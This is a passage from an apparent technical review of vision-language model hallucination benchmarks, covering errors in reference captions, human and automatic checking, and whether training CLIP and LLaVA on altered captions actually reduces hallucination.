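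Writing style could still affect rankings. If one model writes the reference and another makes the edit, a captioner might recognize its own wording and rank it higher, even when the reference contains no errors. A tester could separate this effect from grounding by having one model paraphrase both captions, but the paraphrases would also need checking.

### Checking by people

A human checker can remove every kind of faulty item described above, but only by looking at the image and both captions. Before Kargi and colleagues checked the half-truth test by hand, a VLM screened the false details against the images, and Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, reviewed those details and suggested replacements.

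The researchers do not report how many false details they discarded. The closest substitute is an audit of their unchecked training data, in which the VLM flagged 26.4% of the altered objects and attributes, and 22.8% of the altered relations, as accidentally true. These figures can't be used as discard rates for the test because Claude's replacements may have fixed some bad edits there before the final inspection. The figure for relations is especially uncertain because the VLM often disagreed with people about relations.

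Kargi and colleagues describe checks only for the false details. The short description and the true addition come from the original caption, so errors in that caption could remain. This matters most for their three-way comparison, which requires the true addition to score highest. If the original caption wrongly mentioned a horse, a model that lowered its score when the horse was added would fail the item.

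Correcting the reference before editing it addresses this problem. Wang and colleagues paid an annotation company 12 yuan for each accurate caption and 17 for each caption with errors, or about 15,000 yuan for the 1,000 captions. The company's annotators checked each other's work, and the researchers returned any batch with an acceptance rate below 97%. This makes the references much more accurate, though some errors may remain.

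People also disagree about subtle errors. For AlignBench, Saito and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.28 overall, 0.40 for CogVLM's captions and 0.22 for GPT-4o's. The annotators gave the same label to GPT-4o's sentences 86% of the time, but because most of those sentences are correct, chance alone would produce about 82% agreement (calculated from the kappa). The few errors that GPT-4o makes therefore seem hard for people to agree on.

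The researchers' review should make the final labels more accurate than these figures suggest. But if 3% of the labels on GPT-5's captions were wrong, there would be almost half as many wrong labels as hallucinated sentences.

### Leaving out uncertain cases

With the "unknown" label in HalDec-Bench, annotators don't have to guess whether an object too small to recognize is really there. Without it, some labels would be invalid or reversed. But leaving out such cases also changes what the test measures, because captioners are likely to make mistakes on small and unclear details. A detector could do well on the remaining sentences and still miss many of the errors in real captions.

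A ranking test needs to exclude fewer captions, because an uncertain phrase that appears in both captions of a pair doesn't affect which one is better. Annotators only need to be sure about the edited detail. For example, a caption that mentions a cool breeze can still test whether a model detects a change in the sofa's colour. The mention of a breeze would make the whole sentence unusable for AUROC or for filtering.

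### Filtering with a strong detector

Automatic filtering is cheaper than human checking. Saito and colleagues had Llama 4 rate model-written sentences and kept the highest-scoring 20%. This lowered the share of wrong sentences for every captioner, most for weak ones such as ShareGPT. For GPT-4o, the share fell from 8.2% to 5.0%.

The filter discards four fifths of the text for a modest gain. GPT-4o's captions contain about 1,050 wrong sentences and 11,740 correct ones. The filter would leave about 130 wrong sentences, while keeping a random 20% would leave about 210. It would also discard some 9,300 correct sentences. This may be acceptable for training data, which is plentiful. But about one in twenty of the remaining sentences would still be wrong, which is too many for a test in which the best models differ by a point or two.

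Filtering may still help with training. Saito and colleagues trained CLIP on about a million captions written by Qwen2, chosen either at random or by a newer Qwen model. They measured how often the right image or caption appeared in the top five search results. Compared with random selection, filtering raised three of the four scores by 1.3 to 2.4 points and lowered the fourth by 0.6.

The errors that remain after filtering are systematic. Llama 4's bias toward opening sentences is likely to leave too many general statements in the filtered text, and errors about number and direction are also likely to remain because detectors often miss them. If the detector or a similar model is then tested on this text, the remaining errors are the ones it is most likely to accept.

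Combining detectors reduces this problem somewhat. Averaging the ratings of Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini raised the AUROC on GPT-4o's captions from 69.7% for GPT-5-mini alone to 73.9%. On Llama 4's own captions, the average was slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone, and on Gemini 3 Pro's it reached only 57.9%. The best captioners write references with the fewest errors, but detectors have the most trouble finding those errors.

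Filtering sentences works better than filtering whole captions when captions are long, since most long captions would contain at least one low-rated sentence. Removing such a sentence loses some detail, and later sentences that refer to it may need editing.

Another approach is to give the captioner reliable information in advance. In *FarSLIP*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a VLM the types and positions of objects in satellite images before it wrote the captions. This should help with missing or misidentified objects, but the labels don't specify every colour or relation, and models had produced some of them.

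### Using several captioners

Using references from several captioners makes it harder for a model to benefit from its own mistakes. Researchers can then also report results separately for each captioner, as HalDec-Bench does, and leave out a model's own captions when comparing it with other models.

Leaving out each model's own captions isn't enough for a fair comparison, because the remaining sets differ in difficulty. On captions from all eight captioners in the main results, Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5 by 1.9 points. Excluding only each model's own captions from its score increases the lead to 4.5 points, partly because this removes the hardest text in the benchmark from Gemini 3 Pro's score. On the six sets of captions that neither model wrote, the lead is 2.6 points.

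Using several captioners doesn't catch mistakes that they all make. If a sign is too small for any of them to read, or if they all expect a fork beside a plate, their agreement is weak evidence that the description is true. Checking the description with another VLM also misses these mistakes, so a person still has to look at the image.

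## Whether training on altered captions reduces hallucination

If a high ranking score reflects grounding, training that raises the score should also help a model recognize errors that VLMs make themselves and write captions with fewer errors. If the score reflects something narrower, such as familiarity with one kind of edit, training could raise it sharply while changing little else. Researchers have trained both CLIP and text-generating VLMs this way, and most results look more like the second case.

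### Training CLIP on OHD-Caps

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP on 16,000 images from COCO and Flickr30K, using the same procedure for altering captions as in their 28-way test, OHD-Caps. CLIP's ordinary training compares each image with its own caption and with the captions of other images in the batch. They added the altered captions to this comparison:

loss = −log [exp(s(c, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(t, i)/τ)]

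Here c is the accurate caption, i the image, s the similarity and τ a scaling factor. The sum runs over every caption t in the comparison, including c. The loss shrinks as the accurate caption's score increases relative to the others.

Two further terms, called margin losses, set minimum gaps between scores. One penalizes the model unless the accurate caption scores higher than the others by a fixed amount. The other requires altered captions to score higher than the captions of unrelated images, because an altered caption is still partly right. Adding the altered captions to the ordinary loss raises the smaller CLIP model's score on OHD-Caps from 14.3% to 80.1%, and the margin losses add only 2.4 points, bringing it to 82.5%.

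The model also improves on nocaps images, from 10.2% to 82.0%, although its training included none of them. But GPT-4 edited the captions in the same way for training and testing. Training on only 160 images raised the larger CLIP model from about 20% to 60%. That is hardly enough images to teach CLIP to recognize many new objects, so the training probably changes how information CLIP already had affects the score, or teaches CLIP patterns in the edits.

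Reduced hallucination can't explain all of the improvement. To reach 82.5%, the tuned model must also score the reference above most of the captions made by deletion, which are usually still true. So besides learning to reject false objects, it has learned to prefer fuller descriptions or the wording of the original captions.

### LLaVA-1.5 with the tuned encoder

Liu and colleagues tested whether the training helps a model that writes text by rebuilding LLaVA-1.5 with a tuned version of its image encoder, the part of CLIP that turns an image into vectors. The table shows results for the version they trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights. AMBER is another hallucination benchmark, with its own images and object labels.

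| Measure | Original CLIP | Tuned CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy of CLIP alone, OHD-Caps | 23.3% | 88.8% |
| Yes-or-no object questions on nocaps, F1 | 80.2% | 83.2% |
| COCO captions with a false object | 58.2% | 56.8% |
| False objects among those mentioned, COCO | 16.4% | 14.9% |
| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 33.4% | 30.1% |
| False objects among those mentioned, AMBER | 7.2% | 6.1% |

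(The paper's labels for the two kinds of rate seem to be swapped between its COCO and AMBER results. The table assigns the larger figure to whole captions, as is usual for these benchmarks.)

The increase from 80.2% to 83.2% comes from a version of POPE that Liu and colleagues extended to nocaps images, and it partly reflects LLaVA's weaker tendency to say yes. Half the objects asked about were present, and LLaVA answered yes to 65.6% of the questions with the original encoder and 52.3% with the tuned one. Its precision and recall imply that, with the tuned encoder, it wrongly said yes to about 19% of the absent objects, down from 37%, but missed 15% of the present ones, up from 8%.

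Ranking accuracy rose by 65 points, but the share of COCO captions containing a false object fell by only 1.4 points. The captions were no shorter and mentioned almost as many of the real objects as before, so the model didn't reduce false objects by saying much less. However, a drop this small could come from chance variation between training runs.

### The dispute over the image encoder

Liu and colleagues see these results as evidence that CLIP's image encoder contributes to hallucination. Oh and Hwang argue that the encoder is not the main cause, because F-CLIPScore does much better on OHD-Caps with the same image vectors and no training.

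Oh and Hwang also compared CLIP's vectors before and after OHD-Caps training. The text vectors of accurate and altered captions changed in different ways. The image vectors changed too, but about equally whether or not CLIP had originally ranked the image correctly. They suggest that the training mainly made the text encoder better at telling captions apart.

This could explain why so little of the ranking gain reached LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder and discards its text encoder. Kargi and colleagues provide some support. When they tuned only CLIP's text encoder, leaving the image vectors unchanged, CLIP preferred the true description over a half-truth with a false entity 74.4% of the time, up from 40.2%. But tuning only the image encoder worked almost as well, at 72.0%, so such a gain can also come from the image encoder.

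Oh and Hwang's other arguments are weaker. They say that LLaVA's accuracy on COCO object questions fell from 85.4% to 81.2% with the tuned encoder. But the same table in Liu and colleagues' paper gives a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 85.1%, which imply an accuracy of about 88%, so the 81.2% is probably a misprint.

They also used F-CLIPScore to filter the data for the first stage of LLaVA's training. Discarding the lowest-scoring 30% raised POPE accuracy from 50.6% to 55.5%, but the other four cut-offs gave accuracies between 50.1% and 51.8%. Since guessing gives 50%, these models had barely learned the task, and the one better result may be due to chance.

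The two papers do not necessarily conflict. CLIP's image vectors can contain enough information to reject many false objects, and changing the encoder can still help LLaVA slightly. Neither result shows how much of LLaVA's hallucination comes from the encoder and how much from the language model that processes its output.

### Training on separate details

Kargi and colleagues also trained CLIP to avoid preferring half-truths. Their model, CS-CLIP, learns from parts of captions as well as whole ones. For an image of a brown horse, training raises the score of "brown horse" above that of "white horse". The model never trains on the half-truth comparison, but it improves on that comparison from 34.0% to 76.4% on the main COCO set. It also ranks the description with a true addition first, the short description second and the description with a false addition last 58.2% of the time, more often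 than the original CLIP, so it has not just learned to penalize longer text.

Average accuracy in choosing the caption for an image rose by only 5.8 points on 16 other benchmarks, including ARO, SugarCrepe and Winoground. The paper's experiments with different training signals show that half-truth accuracy is a poor predictor of this wider improvement.

| Training on COCO | Half-truth accuracy | Average of 16 benchmarks |
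|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 34.0% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary captions | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| Captions and shuffled copies | 53.8% | 55.3% |
| Captions and altered details | 76.2% | 54.8% |
| All of these (CS-CLIP) | 76.4% | 57.8% |

Training on captions with altered details raised half-truth accuracy by 32 points and the average on the other benchmarks by two, compared with training on ordinary captions alone. Shuffled captions helped more on the other benchmarks but much less on half-truths. CS-CLIP's average accuracy on standard object classification tests fell from 63.6% to 59.9%. Training on ordinary captions alone accounts for 1.6 points of that loss.

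*SPECS* trains a version of LongCLIP to raise its score for true details and lower it for false ones. The resulting model, SPEC, averages 92.9% on the two specificity rates, up from 67.8%. Its scores also correlate better with human ratings of detailed captions written by VLMs, at 0.52 compared with 0.17 for the model before this training and 0.22 for ordinary CLIP.

This is the clearest case in this section of training on altered captions helping with text that models wrote themselves. However, the ratings cover only 500 captions of 100 images and measure overall quality, which can include completeness. The training gives ten times as much weight to rewarding true details as to penalizing false ones, so better detection of hallucinations may explain only part of the higher correlation.

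The training also badly damaged the model's other abilities. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard object-recognition test, fell from 59.9% to 11.0%. The model's success rate at finding the right long caption for an image in a collection fell from 75.8% to 0.3%. *SPECS* attributes this to captions whose vectors are close to those of many images. Such a caption can be retrieved for the wrong image even if the model correctly ranks different versions of one caption.

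### TripletCLIP and natural errors

Other models trained on altered captions show no such gain. TripletCLIP, which was also trained on images generated to match the altered captions, could hardly detect natural errors when Saito and colleagues tested it. Its AUROC averaged 52.0% and was no higher than 54.0% for any captioner. They did not test the original CLIP model, so their results don't show whether the training had any effect.

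*SPECS* compares TripletCLIP with the original CLIP and with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on captions with swapped words. The third column below shows how often false details raise the score, calculated as 100% minus the published rate at which they lower it, ignoring ties.

| Model | True detail raises score | False detail raises score | Correlation with human ratings |
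|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6% | 31.7% | 0.22 |
| NegCLIP | 55.0% | 21.2% | 0.09 |
| TripletCLIP | 53.3% | 29.8% | 0.17 |
| SPEC | 95.4% | 9.6% | 0.52 |

Adding a false detail to a caption raises NegCLIP's score less often than CLIP's, but so does adding a true one, so part of the change is a general tendency to score additions lower. TripletCLIP loses much more on true details than it gains on false ones. Both models also agree with human ratings less than CLIP does. All three can process only 77 tokens, which limits their agreement on long captions, but this shared limit can't explain why NegCLIP and TripletCLIP do worse than CLIP.

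### Preference training on injected errors

Training can also act directly on the model that writes the captions. The most common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs consisting of a preferred text a and a rejected text b for the same image. It adjusts the model to increase

log [P(a | i) / P₀(a | i)] − log [P(b | i) / P₀(b | i)],

where P is the current likelihood and P₀ is the likelihood before training. With an accurate caption as a and an altered one as b, this resembles training on a likelihood ranking test. The difference can grow because the accurate caption becomes more probable, or just because the altered one becomes less probable.

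Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, had a VLM create its own altered captions. The model first describes an image, and its description is used as the preferred text even though it may contain errors. A program then picks an object that the model often mentions alongside those in the description. Without seeing the image, the model writes a sentence about this object, beginning with a phrase such as "There is a". This replaces a sentence in the description, usually towards the end, where hallucinations are more common.

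After training on altered captions, the share of captions with a false object fell from 51.0% to 38.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 44.4% to 23.8% for Qwen2-VL. LLaVA's word predictions also depended more on whether it was given the image, which is evidence of better grounding. However, its F1 on POPE did not improve.

The type of injected error made a large difference for LLaVA.

| How the rejected caption differs | Captions with a false object after training |
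|---|---|
| No training | 51.0% |
| New sentence about a likely object | 38.1% |
| New sentence about a random object | 44.4% |
| Likely object's name swapped in | 49.6% |
| New sentence with no object specified | 66.7% |

Swapping in a single word, the method closest to how FOIL alters captions, had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues think such swaps often clash with the rest of the text, which makes the error too obvious to learn much from. When the program specified no object, the new sentences were often not hallucinations, and training on them made the model worse. These results measure the captions the trained models write, not how well the models rank altered captions.

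A model's own errors may be better training material than injected ones. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) compared several trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on AMBER. Without this additional training, 7.9% of the objects the model mentioned were hallucinated. Two methods that inject errors, HALVA and POVID, lowered this to 6.8% and 5.4%. Four that use text sampled from the model lowered it to between 1.8% and 2.9%. But the methods also differ in their data and in how they determine which text is better, so the source of the errors may not account for the whole gap.

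### Fewer errors or fewer objects

A lower hallucination rate can also come from naming fewer objects. Lee (2026), in *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, tested how much of the improvement from preference training this explains. Lee took LLaVA-1.5 without preference training and made it end captions earlier by adding a constant to the score of the end-of-caption token. Lee increased the constant until the model named the same share of the objects present as a preference-trained model did, then compared the two models' hallucination rates.

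For three of the four trained models, stopping earlier reproduced 58% to 86% of the reduction in false objects. None of these three is described as learning from inserted errors. Accounts differ on the fourth and most relevant model, HA-DPO. Lee says its rejected texts contain inserted hallucinations, while Nam and Jeong say it corrects errors in model-written text.

Training LLaVA with HA-DPO lowered its share of false objects by 2.3 points, but the trained model also named fewer real objects. When LLaVA without HA-DPO stopped early enough to name equally few real objects, the trained model's share of false objects was 1.5 points higher (95% interval: 4.4 points higher to 1.3 points lower), so the comparison showed no clear advantage for HA-DPO.

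In Lee's tests, POVID, which does inject errors, lowered the share of false objects by only 0.72 points, though it named no fewer of the real ones. Lu and colleagues report a much larger reduction for POVID, from 13.7% to 9.0%. Different prompts or model versions could explain the gap, but the gain is not stable across evaluations.

Lu and colleagues' method needs the same check. Its rejected captions contain added sentences about objects that are not in the image, so a model trained this way could learn to mention fewer additional objects, including ones that are in the image.

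### Gains that don't need the image

A more direct test is to train a VLM to choose between accurate and altered text, then measure both its choices and its hallucinations. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) comes close to this test, but uses short answers instead of captions. Each question has one correct answer and two altered ones, such as a different colour or the opposite direction. Training raises the likelihood of the correct answer above that of either altered one.

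LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on new questions of this kind rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, which was not statistically significant. With a blank grey image in place of the photograph, it rose from 39.2% to 44.6%. The model had therefore learned more about which answers were likely than about checking them against the picture. The altered answers had no measurable effect, since training only on the correct answers gave almost the same result.

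The training did not reduce object hallucination either. After training, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 62% of POPE's adversarial questions, up from 43%, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. Training only on correct answers caused a similar shift, so the altered answers were not the cause.

A newer model, LLaVA-NeXT, improved by 6.9 points with the photograph and 3.6 points without it. Its accuracy on a separate benchmark's questions about object positions rose from 62.8% to 85.9%. This kind of training can therefore improve a model's use of the image. However, Chodavarapu ran POPE only on LLaVA-1.5, so it is unknown whether LLaVA-NeXT also hallucinated less.

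### Learning to recognize the edits

Training on altered captions may teach a model to recognize edited text. If GPT-4 adds objects using certain phrases, the model can learn to give those phrases low scores without checking whether the objects are in the image. The simplest test is to have a different language model alter the captions. CS-CLIP learned from edits by Qwen, and its half-truth accuracy falls from 76.4% to 67.2% when Mistral writes the false details. That is still far above the original CLIP's 28.6%.

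Kargi and colleagues also trained a version on Mistral's edits. The version trained on Qwen's edits did better even on Mistral's false details, with 70.2% against 65.5% for entities and 63.4% against 55.0% for relations. If each version had mainly learned its own editor's style, the Mistral version should have done better on these. A style specific to one editor therefore can't explain most of CS-CLIP's gain, though the two language models may edit in similar ways.

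A clearer limit is that training on one type of error may not reduce another. When Kargi and colleagues trained a model on whole captions with altered entities, it ranked the true description above one with a false relation only 36.5% of the time. Adding altered relations to the training raised this to 82.7%. Oh and Hwang give a similar example for CLIP trained on OHD-Caps. Its top-ranked caption for a street scene was no longer one that added a car and a chair, but one that replaced the children with dogs and the racquet with a frisbee.

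Chodavarapu trained models on questions whose correct answer was always "left" or "right", with "above" and "below" appearing only as wrong answers, and found evidence of another shortcut. On new questions of the same kind, LLaVA-NeXT did not improve when the correct answer was "above" or "below", perhaps because it had learned to reject those words. On the vertical questions in the separate benchmark, both options were vertical, so rejecting the words could not help. Accuracy on these questions still rose by 13.4 points, about two thirds of the gain from training on all the directions. The model had apparently learned both a shortcut and something more general about position.

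For OHD-Caps, the most informative test would have GPT-4 add true details to some captions and false details to others, with the same instructions about wording. A model that had learned GPT-4's style would score captions lower after either kind of addition, while one that relied on the image would do so only when the details were false. A stricter test would pair each edited caption with two images, one that contains the added object and one that doesn't, so that the text would be identical in both cases.

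*PerturboLLaVA* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts misleading text in the question instead of altering the answer. For example, a question about the colour of a green banana might follow a remark that bananas turn yellow as they ripen. The model trains only on the correct answer, so it can't learn to reject edited answers by their style. It could still learn to ignore remarks of that kind, so a test of this method would need misleading text from a different source.
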